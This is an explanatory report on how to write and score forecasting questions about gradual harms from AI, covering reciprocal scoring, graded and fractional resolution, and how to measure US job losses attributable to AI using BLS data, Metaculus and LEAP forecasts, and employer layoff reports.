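Forecasters judged by a panel that votes decades from now would wait decades for a reward, and some harms would leave nobody able to pay them. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring to avoid the wait. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, and each forecaster is scored on how close their answer is to the other group's median. If you think the other group is competent and has roughly the same information as you, your best guess at its median is your own honest estimate.

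They tested the method on questions with known answers and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring against the outcome. They also used it to forecast how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, where nobody can observe the results of policies that governments didn't choose. The Forecasting Research Institute then used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses the tournament's results.

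The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared errors. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A forecaster who had said 60% would have a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.96 for one who had said 2% (lower is better). If reciprocal scoring had used the superforecasters' 2% as the target, the first forecaster would have a squared error of 0.34 and the second an error of zero. Forecasters who expected to disagree with the superforecasters would therefore have scored better by reporting the 2% they expected from them than by reporting their own estimate.

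The choice of target group can also determine the result. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and its AI experts put it at 3%. A forecaster trying to match the experts should therefore give an answer about eight times higher than one trying to match the superforecasters.

A similar problem affects Kleros and UMA, cryptocurrency-based systems that settle disputes by vote and reward voters for siding with the majority. Their designers rely on the truth being a focal point, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that many, and perhaps most, real disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the right answer were obvious. Whether people have lost meaningful control over their institutions is probably such a dispute. The COVID-19 questions at least concerned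 a definite quantity, the number of deaths, even if nobody could observe it. With an undefined word like "disempowerment", forecasters would partly be guessing which definition the other group was using.

Panel members should therefore get a flat fee, with no bonus for voting with the majority. Reciprocal scoring is more useful for giving forecasters early feedback on a question that a panel will settle later. If the two groups of forecasters agree in 2027 and the panel contradicts both in 2032, the panel's vote should still determine the final scores.

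## Resolving to a degree instead of Yes or No

The nine judges on the bank panel can answer only Yes or No. If they all conclude that banks ended 49% of the customer relationships without an employee examining the case, the answer is No, but at 51% the answer is Yes, although customers would hardly notice the difference. Graded resolution avoids this abrupt switch by making the answer a level or an amount. Part B could take any of four graded forms.

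| Form | Question | Answer if the share is 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer | What percentage of the relationships did banks end without an employee examining the case? | 37% |
| Ordered scale | Was that share below 25%, from 25% to just under 50%, from 50% to just under 75%, or higher? | 25% to just under 50% |
| Ladder | Was it at least 25%? At least 50%? At least 75%? | Yes, No, No |
| Fractional resolution | Did banks end the relationships without an employee examining the case? | 0.37 |

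A numerical question takes forecasters the most work because they have to judge how likely every possible value is. An ordered scale needs one probability for each level, and a ladder needs one for each threshold. Fractional resolution needs only one number, which is convenient but loses a lot of information.

### What the platforms allow

On Metaculus, forecasters answer a numerical question by drawing a curve over the possible values. The score is the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the correct value, so a flat curve, which has a height of 1, scores 0. If a forecaster spreads nearly all the probability evenly between 30% and 50%, the curve is about 5 high in that range, and an answer of 49% scores ln 5 ≈ 1.6. An answer of 51% scores −4.6, the same as an answer of 100%, because the curve at both points has only the minimum height of 0.01 that Metaculus adds to every curve. The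 rule itself gives no credit for being close, although real curves on the site have tails, which make the drop less abrupt.

The question writer also has to choose a range. A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so both ends can be closed. Other quantities need an open end, and the platform then scores any value beyond it as if the question had asked only whether the value would fall outside the range. For example, a question about the highest rate of US core inflation in 2021 resolved as "> 6.5". In a question about harm, a figure just past the limit would be scored the same as a disaster, so the range should extend well beyond the worst outcome that forecasters take seriously.

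Experts in LEAP give percentiles instead of a curve. Murphy and colleagues report that, for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave a 50th percentile of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%. The 25th percentile implies a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%, which is the same kind of answer an expert would give for one step of a ladder.

Ordered scales work less well on some sites. Metaculus scores a multiple-choice forecast only on the probability given to the correct option, so a forecaster who was off by one level may score no better than one who was off by three. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of a forecasting research project, describes the same weakness in the usual Brier score. The site therefore has a special scoring rule for ordered options.

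A ladder works on any platform that allows Yes/No questions. Metaculus can put the steps on one page as a question group, but it scores each step independently and doesn't force the forecasts to be consistent. The community could give 20% to "at least 50%" and 30% to "at least 75%", even though any result that meets the second threshold also meets the first. In tournaments, Metaculus can reduce the weight of closely correlated questions, so that a ladder about one harm doesn't count as much as several unrelated questions.

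A Yes/No question on Metaculus can resolve only as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. On Manifold, a market's creator can resolve it to any percentage. If a market resolves to 30%, 100 YES shares pay 30 units of the site's play money and 100 NO shares pay 70. Manifold advises creators to resolve fully to Yes or No unless they have a good justification. But only moderators and staff can cancel a market, so a creator who can't tell what happened may be tempted to choose a percentage in the middle.

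Some real-money markets pay fractions for that reason. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Resolution* listed a rare "Unknown/50-50" result, used when neither answer applies, in which each side's token pays $0.50. Kalshi, a US exchange, filed a rule in November 2024 that lets it choose a fair split of the payout when missing data leave the outcome unclear. Kalshi's settlement records now include a "scalar" category for contracts that pay part of the usual dollar, according to its list of software changes.

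A 50-50 result, which pays 50 cents per token, means that the question had no clear answer, not that half the harm occurred. The chance of such a result also distorts the price. Suppose a trader gives a harm a 5% chance of occurring but also expects a 10% chance of a 50-50 result. A Yes token is then worth 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = $0.095, nearly twice the $0.05 it would be worth based on the trader's belief about the harm alone.

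### What a forecast of 0.3 means

The two basic scores both work for fractions. If a question resolves to *y*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the forecast was *p*, the scores are:

- Brier: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic: −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

When *y* is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary scores. Suppose a forecaster is uncertain about *y* but expects it to average *m*. The expected Brier score is (*p* − *m*)² plus the variance of *y*. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the best choice is *p* = *m*. The logarithmic score is linear in *y*, so its expected value is −[*m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*)]. This is lowest where *m*/*p* = (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*), which again gives *p* = *m*.

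Both scores therefore reward forecasters for honestly reporting their mean, and the forecast shows only that mean. For example, one forecaster may be certain that a harm will reach 30% of its maximum, while another sees a 30% chance of the maximum and a 70% chance of no harm. Both should answer 0.3, so readers can't tell the two forecasts apart before the question resolves, even though the first forecaster expects a Brier score of 0 and the second expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

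On a question about gradual harm, a forecast of 0.3 could mean either a steady loss that is already under way or a risk of total collapse, and these call for different policies. The price in a market that pays fractions is ambiguous in the same way.

Under the logarithmic score, both forecasters expect a score of 0.61, so the one who knew the exact answer appears to have done badly. A platform can correct this by subtracting −[*y* ln *y* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *y*)], the best possible score for that outcome. The correction doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting honestly.

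### Ladders and the ranked probability score

A ladder with three steps separates the two beliefs at once.

| | Certain of a 30% harm | 30% chance of total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional forecast | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| At least 25% of the maximum | 100% | 30% |
| At least 50% | 0% | 30% |
| At least 75% | 0% | 30% |

The steps have to suit the harm, so a ladder for slow change needs a low first step. If the first forecaster were certain of a 20% harm, they would put 0% on all three steps, just as they would if they were certain of no harm.

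Adding up the Brier scores for the steps gives the ranked probability score (RPS), a standard score for forecasts on an ordered scale. A scale with *K* levels has *K* − 1 thresholds between them, and the score is

RPS = (*P*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*P*ₖ₋₁ − *O*ₖ₋₁)², with *k* = *K*.

Each *P* is the forecast probability of reaching that threshold, and each *O* is 1 if the outcome reached it and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Some authors divide the total by *K* − 1, which doesn't change which forecaster scores best.

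Suppose banks ended 60% of the relationships without an employee examining the case, which is the third of the four levels in the bank example. Forecaster A gave the levels 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, from lowest to highest. Forecaster B gave them 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%. Both gave 30% to the correct level, and both get an ordinary Brier score of 0.76, summed over the four levels. But A gets a better RPS, because A put most of the remaining probability right next to the correct level.

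| Threshold | A's forecast | B's forecast | Reached? | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| At least 50% | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| At least 75% | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RPS | | | | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The total is a proper score because each squared error is one. A ladder on an ordinary Yes/No platform that uses Brier scores therefore works as an ordered scale with the right scoring rule. For numerical answers, a continuous version of the RPS covers every possible threshold. Under it, the forecaster who spread the probability between 30% and 50% would score only slightly worse if the answer were 51% than if it were 49%.

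### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP has asked about AI's overall effect on the world using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in *On the Edge*. The scale ranks inventions by their effect on society, much as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes. LEAP asked panelists how likely AI's "net impact on human society", compared with that of past technologies, was to reach each level by the end of 2040. The last column of the table gives the experts' average answers in spring 2026.

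| Level | Description | LEAP's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | A brand of windshield wipers, the VCR, credit cards | 30% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% |

Nobody will score these forecasts. In the criteria that Murphy and colleagues print, the institute and the panel are the resolution body, but the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". The institute instead offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations and paid nothing for accuracy.

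The answers are still useful for tracking opinion, because the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to many of the same people twice, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but barely changed for the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

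The scale measures the size of AI's impact, so the rise doesn't necessarily show growing alarm. A cure for most diseases could reach level 10 as easily as the end of human control. Even the word "net" is unclear, because a panelist might let large benefits cancel large harms. In a separate LEAP question from the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. That question covers a different place and period, so combining the two sets of answers would not produce a forecast of harm. LEAP asked about particular harms in another survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. They included losses from cybercrime and the chance of a leading economy sliding into authoritarian rule.

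A panel in 2040 could place AI on Silver's scale, and the institute could score the old forecasts with the RPS. But for a question about harm, the levels would need new descriptions based, for example, on how many people lost access to something important and whether they could get it back.

### Who picks the fraction, and who acts on it?

Graded resolution has an obvious weakness, because somebody has to choose the number. If a regulator publishes the share of cases that no employee examined, the resolver only has to copy it. Without such a figure, the resolver has a lot of freedom, and critics have no threshold to check the answer against. The best remedy is to give a panel of the kind already described written examples of several levels and take the median of the judges' answers. Judges also need a way to say that they don't know what happened. Otherwise they will answer 0.5, which looks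 the same as a judgment that the harm was halfway up the scale.

Small errors by the judges also matter less when a question resolves to a degree. Suppose the true share is 48% and the panel's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A question with a 50% threshold would wrongly resolve Yes about 42% of the time, and a forecaster who had said 5% would then get a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. On a fractional question, the same error adds only 0.01 to everyone's expected score and leaves the best forecast unchanged, provided the errors average out to zero. If forecasters expect the panel to overestimate the share by 10 points, they will add 10 points to their forecasts.

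A ladder version of Part B could read:

> **Part B (graded).** If Part A resolves Yes, then in the first year that met the threshold, did banks end at least 25%, 50% and 75% of those relationships without an employee first examining the customer's case? Each percentage is a separate question. An estimate from the FCA or a committee of the UK Parliament, published by 30 June 2032, settles every question it is precise enough to answer. For any other question, each of the nine judges writes down a percentage or "cannot tell" in a secret ballot in October 2032, and the median percentage decides. If fewer than seven judges give a percentage, the platform cancels the questions that are still open.

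Judges can also use vague evidence with this version. If a parliamentary report states only that banks ended "more than half" of the relationships this way, that settles the first two steps, and the judges have to decide only the last one.

A harder problem is that the steps on a scale may not be equal. Moving from level 7 to level 8 on Silver's scale may be a much smaller change than moving from 9 to 10, but a mean of 8.06 is calculated as if the steps were equal. Murphy and colleagues call the scale "roughly logarithmic" without giving a ratio. The experts' 11% for level 10 would account for about 80% of the total impact they expect if each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, but only about a third if each level meant twice the impact.

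Publishing the probability of each level, or the median level, requires no assumption about the distance between levels. But scoring with the RPS gives every threshold equal weight. A question writer who thinks the top threshold matters three times as much as the others can multiply its squared error by three, and the score stays proper as long as the weight is fixed before anyone forecasts.

Finally, a good argument against fractional resolution is that people who have to act often need a clear threshold. A regulator either opens an inquiry or doesn't, and "somewhat harmful" doesn't help it decide. A fractional forecast doesn't show how likely the harm is to cross a threshold. For example, a forecast of 0.3 is compatible with any probability from 0% to 60% that the harm will reach half its maximum. The probability is 0% if the forecaster is certain that the harm will be 30% of its maximum,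 and 60% if the forecaster sees a 60% chance of exactly half the maximum and a 40% chance of no harm.

The argument doesn't work against numerical questions or ladders. A full curve gives the probability of crossing any threshold, including one a regulator thinks of later. A ladder includes only the thresholds somebody chose in advance, but different people can use different steps. A consumer group might start a campaign at 25% while Parliament waits for 50%. If a law or a company's policy already names a trigger, the question writer should set one of the steps at that trigger.

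## Resolving questions about jobs lost to AI

Lost jobs are easier to count than most gradual harms because governments have kept labour statistics for decades. But resolving a question about jobs lost to AI requires knowing both whether employment fell and whether AI was the cause. Official statistics can usually show the first, but no official series shows the second, so a question writer has to find another way to establish the cause or leave AI out of the question.

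### Three counts of American jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes three counts that could resolve a question about employment.

| Source | What it counts | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (CPS) | People in and out of work | Monthly | Hard to narrow down to one occupation |
| Payroll survey (CES) | Jobs on employers' payrolls, by industry | Monthly, less than a month late | No occupations |
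| Occupational survey (OEWS) | Jobs in about 830 occupations | Yearly; the May 2025 figures came out in May 2026 | No independent contractors |

The household survey produces the official unemployment rate and can date a general rise in unemployment to the month. It counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past month, so those who give up looking drop out of the rate. The survey's response rate has also fallen over the past decade, according to Beech (2026) in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The payroll survey can date a loss to a month and an industry. But if a bank replaces its call-centre staff with software and hires the same number of engineers, its headcount doesn't change. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* points out that payroll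 figures also don't record why employment changed.

OEWS (Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics) counts jobs by occupation, which suits questions about AI because AI takes over particular kinds of work. But it leaves out freelance translators and illustrators, who may be among the first to lose work. BLS also advises caution in using OEWS to follow trends, and two features of the survey help explain why. First, according to Chmura, a labour-data company, the survey collects its responses from employers over three years. If BLS simply averaged those years, a sudden loss of 30% of an occupation's jobs would show up as three steps of 10 points. The real weighting is more complicated, but OEWS is still a poor tool for dating a sudden loss. Second, the government sometimes revises its list of occupations. After the 2018 revision, BLS had to publish two years of figures under "hybrid" codes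 because some responses used the old list.

The table's figures for customer service representatives are an example of how much the choice of source can matter. The OEWS figures come from Murphy and colleagues and the Daily Herald, and the household figures come from FRED's *Employed full time*.

| Change in customer service representatives | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
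| OEWS, all employees, May to May | −4.6% | −4.8% | −9.2% |
| Household survey, full-time employees, yearly average | −10.2% | −0.4% | −10.6% |

The sources roughly agree over two years. But a question on whether the occupation would shrink by at least 4% between 2024 and 2025 would have resolved Yes under OEWS and No under the household survey. The baseline year also matters, since the household survey's count for 2025 was still 3.5% above its count for 2021.

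### The Metaculus hub

The largest set of public forecasts on this subject is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which launched in spring 2026. The tournament behind it opened with 93 questions on occupations, wages, working hours, degrees and the wider economy. It offers $35,000 in prizes, some of which Metaculus won't award until 2036. Anyone can forecast, and five professional forecasters must also explain their reasoning.

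The questions about occupations resolve using OEWS data under the 2025 classifications. If BLS later splits or merges occupations, the resolver has to map the new figures back to the 2025 list so that relabelled jobs aren't counted as lost. The mapping will only be approximate if BLS moves part of one occupation into another.

These were the median Metaculus forecasts on 5 December 2026. The last column gives the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

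| Employment compared with 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employment | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to 4.5% |
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to 4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to 3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −0.5% | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to 3.1% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | not asked | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to 7.8% |
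| Registered nurses | 3.5% | 7.7% | 11.8% | 1.4% to 28.7% |

The median forecasts look mild, but the ranges are wide and are skewed towards losses. Forecasters give a one-in-four chance that the number of software developers will fall by nearly a third or more.

The forecasts were more pessimistic when Metaculus announced the hub. The median forecast for the change in overall employment by 2035 was about −3%, and forecasters expected the three occupations with the worst prospects (developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives) to shrink by 17.2% on average. They now expect those three to shrink by 9.6% on average. By contrast, the BLS projections that Metaculus uses for comparison show employment growing by about 3% over a decade, roughly 5 points above the forecasters' current median.

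### Can a forecast show that AI is the cause?

None of the employment questions in that table mentions AI, and they resolve on the number of jobs regardless of why it changed. But Metaculus argues that the changes its forecasters expect are mainly due to AI, and offers three kinds of evidence.

It treats the BLS projections as a baseline for a world with little or no AI, which is the weakest part of the argument. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS makes conservative adjustments for AI in some occupations. The projections also leave out recessions by design. BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* describes a labour market in which supply meets demand, apart from some people between jobs. A forecaster who allows for a recession in 2035 will therefore predict fewer jobs than BLS does, even if they expect AI to have no effect.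 The projections have a decent record, getting the direction right 86% of the time from 2014 to 2024, but the Cleveland Fed (2026) notes that BLS doesn't design them to predict the effects of sudden new technology.

Metaculus also quotes its professional forecasters, several of whom name AI as the main reason for their numbers. The quotations are good evidence of what those forecasters think, but Metaculus chose them to support its case, and only five of the dozens of people behind each median are professionals. One forecaster quoted elsewhere on the hub is "quite skeptical" that AI caused most of the job losses blamed on it so far.

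The conditional questions are a better test. Metaculus asks what employment will be if AI stops improving on benchmarks, and what it will be if the economy grows.

| Median change in US employment from 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | −0.94% | −2.24% |
| If AI benchmarks stagnate | 0.86% | 0.69% |
| If real GDP grows | −0.41% | −1.18% |

If AI stagnates, the expected fall turns into a small rise. Further AI progress therefore seems to account for about 2.9 of the 5.2 points between the forecasters and BLS in 2035. The other 2.3 points could come from the spread of today's AI, from recessions, or from doubts about the BLS projections. The growth condition removes about half of the expected decline, so a downturn is clearly part of what forecasters have in mind. (AI could also cause the downturn, if unemployed workers stopped spending.)

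These subtractions are rough. Different people answered each question, with 61 forecasters on the unconditional 2035 question and 48 on the stagnation version. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same professionals, which would help. AI stagnation might also come with a collapse in investment that itself eliminates jobs, in which case the comparison would understate AI's effect. Platforms normally score a conditional question only if its condition comes true, so forecasters who think the condition unlikely have little reason to work hard on the stagnation version.

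Even a perfect version of this argument would explain only the forecasts, not the outcome. If employment is 2% lower in 2035, resolving the question will not show whether the forecasters were right about AI or were lucky that a recession reduced employment.

### LEAP's baskets of occupations

LEAP groups 16 occupations into three baskets (white-collar, blue-collar and service) so that no question depends on a single occupation. Its panelists forecast the percentage change in the number of jobs in each basket from January 2025 to the start of 2028 and to the start of 2031. BLS is the resolution source. If it has no figure for an occupation, the resolver uses the closest broader category. If there are no credible figures, the Forecasting Research Institute consults at least three outside experts.

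A basket can hide the loss the question writer worried about. The service basket grew by 0.44% in the year to May 2024.

| Service basket | Change in jobs, May 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +106,620 |
| Waiters and waitresses | +64,840 |
| Childcare workers | +22,730 |
| Elementary school teachers | −16,760 |
| Customer service representatives | −132,780 |
| Total | +44,650 |

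Employment in customer service, the only job in this basket that consists mostly of talking and typing, fell by 4.6%. Increases in the number of nurses and waiters more than offset that loss in the basket's total.

The baskets have smaller faults too. OEWS counts jobs in May, but the question measures change from 1 January 2025, and the criteria don't specify whether the resolver should start from May 2024 or May 2025. For customer service alone, the two May counts differ by 130,180 jobs, or 1.3% of the whole basket. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that panelists saw a wrong total for the blue-collar basket. That total implied growth of 11% in a year, although the percentage printed below it, 2.67%, was correct.

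Like the hub, the baskets don't establish whether AI caused the changes they track. Neither does a later LEAP question on the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expect the share to stay low and that some attribute this to AI, but only in the written reasons for their forecasts.

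### What economists expect

A more careful way to use conditions is to ask the same people for forecasts under several scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents first gave forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They then forecast the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. The survey took about eight hours, and the team asked people to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other.

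Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was specified.

The most important result for jobs is the forecast of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, economists expected it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, which the institute says is equivalent to 10 million jobs. The rest would have happened anyway, largely because the population is ageing. A question that resolved Yes at 55% and counted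 the whole fall as AI's effect would overstate that effect by a factor of about two.

The participation rate also misses some job losses, because a person who loses a job and keeps looking for another still counts as part of the labour force. A question writer should pair it with the unemployment rate, or use the share of adults in work, which falls whether or not people who lose their jobs keep looking.

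The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Resolving a question about AI progress would therefore leave most of the disagreement about jobs unsettled. The sample may be unrepresentative, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but couldn't correct for differences it hadn't measured, such as a greater interest in AI.

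### Asking employers why

The simplest way to find out why somebody lost a job is to ask the employer. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known count of layoffs announced by US employers. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts announced cuts at 75,321 in November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same figures. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced.

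AI's ability to replace workers doesn't grow 16-fold in a month, so the jump probably reflects a few large announcements. Companies can announce cuts years before they make them. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its supply-chain staff by 2030 through automation.

Job cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% compared with the same months of 2025, while Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that total cuts fell by 41%. AI's share must therefore have risen from about 5% to 21%. AI may have displaced more people, but employers may also have started blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

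Companies can have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers can tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. A company that really has replaced people with software may prefer to talk about "restructuring", because customers, unions and politicians might object. Companies probably overstate AI's role when they explain job cuts to investors, and may understate it when they report to a government.

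New York State tried the second kind of reporting in 2025, when it added a checkbox to its official layoff notices for employers whose cuts were due to technology or automation. Employers apparently left it blank in the first months. Beech explains that the federal law behind such notices applies only to larger employers making mass layoffs, excludes remote workers and contractors, and doesn't require anyone to send the notices to the federal government. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. That would produce a better data series, but employers would still decide what counts as AI-related.

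A useful rule would be to ignore vague explanations for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes. For example, someone could check an employer's claim that it is cutting 400 claims handlers because software now reads the claim forms.

Layoff counts also miss jobs that disappear when an employer doesn't replace people who leave. A call centre can shrink through resignations, for example, without its owner announcing any layoffs. The number of customer service representatives fell by about 263,000 between May 2023 and May 2025, more than the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since Challenger began tracking them in 2023. AI may not have caused the whole decline.

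### Comparing exposed workers with others

Economists prefer to infer the cause of job losses from employment data. They sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compare employment among more and less exposed workers before and after capable AI arrived. A recession that hit both groups equally would not affect the comparison.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the study that attracted the most attention. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread, while older workers were much less affected. The Yale Budget Lab, by contrast, found that the mix of occupations across the whole economy had stayed broadly stable.

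Both findings can be right. If the young workers in the first study made up 1% of the workforce (an invented figure), losing 13% of them would cut total employment by 0.13%, too little to notice in national figures. The 13% fall is also relative, so it could mean that exposed jobs shrank by 13% while other jobs held steady, or that other jobs grew by 15% while the number of exposed jobs didn't change.

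Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, which is harder to reconcile with AI being the cause. Something else that affects the same occupations could explain the decline, such as weaker demand for software after a hiring boom. Exposure measures what AI could do, so a firm's staff can be highly exposed even if the firm has never bought an AI product.

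Comparing employment growth in exposed occupations with growth in other occupations can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose 40 million people work in exposed occupations and 80 million work in others. AI displaces 2 million of the first group, and half of them find work in the second. Employment falls by 5% in exposed occupations and grows by 1.25% in the others, a gap of 6.25 percentage points, but the economy has lost less than 1% of its jobs.

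Comparisons between exposed occupations and the rest depend heavily on which occupations go into each group. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed, with about 10 million jobs, shrank by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%. The group lost only about 20,000 jobs overall, but customer service alone lost 130,180. The other 17 occupations must have gained about 110,000, or roughly 1.5%, so without customer service the exposed group would have grown faster than total employment. Leaving out medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, would instead make the group's decline steeper.

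Question writers no longer have to choose the groups themselves. In August 2026 BLS sorted 831 occupations into four levels of exposure, based on three studies of what AI could do and two of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top level, including web developers and customer service representatives. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* says that a high level is not a forecast of job losses, and that the three studies of AI's potential assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The list will become outdated, but a great advantage is that BLS published it before anyone knew which occupations would shrink.

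### A question in three parts

The question below has three separate parts: whether exposed jobs disappeared, whether they did worse than other jobs, and whether AI was the reason. Some occupations were declining long before ChatGPT, so the second part subtracts the earlier gap between exposed jobs and other jobs. The question writer would calculate that gap from old OEWS figures, matched to the current list of occupations, before opening the question. The 4-point gap used here is invented.

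> **Part A.** Will the exposed group have at least 5% fewer jobs in May 2030 than in May 2025? The exposed group is every occupation that BLS placed in the "very high" category in August 2026. The source is OEWS, as shown on the BLS website on 31 December 2031. If BLS has changed its list of occupations, the resolver uses the official BLS mapping to the 2025 list. If there is no such mapping, or BLS has not published the May 2030 figures, the platform annuls all three parts. **Part B.** Will the exposed group's percentage change in jobs over the same period be at least 9 points lower than the comparison group's? The comparison group is every occupation that BLS placed in the "low" or "moderate" category. The gap was 4 points from May 2014 to May 2019, so a Yes requires at least 5 extra points. **Part C.** If Part B resolves Yes, did AI cause at least half of the gap beyond 4 points? The seven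 labour economists listed below vote by secret ballot in June 2032 for the answer they think more likely, or "cannot tell". They may rely on studies that compare employers, regions or countries by how much AI they adopted. An employer's explanation counts as evidence only if the employer names the work that AI took over. At least five votes for Yes, or at least five for No, decide the question. Otherwise the platform annuls Part C, and Parts A and B stand.

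Four invented futures show how the parts work together.

| What happened by 2030 | Exposed jobs | Comparison jobs | Gap | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recession hit everyone | −8% | −4% | 4 points | Yes | No | Not asked |
| AI replaced office workers | −8% | +3% | 11 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms moved office work abroad | −8% | +3% | 11 points | Yes | Yes | No |
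| AI slowed hiring | −1% | +9% | 10 points | No | Yes | Yes |

A question with only Part A would attribute the recession's job losses to AI and miss the slowdown in hiring. Part B corrects both mistakes, but it can't distinguish AI from offshoring because the employment figures are identical in both cases. Only the panel can make that distinction, and it may lack the evidence. Beech notes that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and don't link the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. Five votes for "cannot tell" would be disappointing, but more accurate than attributing every lost office job to AI.

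The threshold in Part B is demanding but reachable. The 18 occupations in the Bloomberg Tax report fell behind total employment by 1 point in a year. At that rate, the gap would be about 5 points by 2030, and it would have to grow nearly twice as fast to reach 9. Those occupations differ from the ones in the question, so the writer should also test the 9-point threshold on past five-year periods.

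## Measuring loss of human influence and weakening oversight

People can keep their jobs and still lose influence if their work becomes approving decisions already made by software. Employment figures won't show this loss, and neither will AI adoption figures, because the same use of AI can leave people with more control or less. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that if everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased to get so much done. The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

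### What the proposed measures would count

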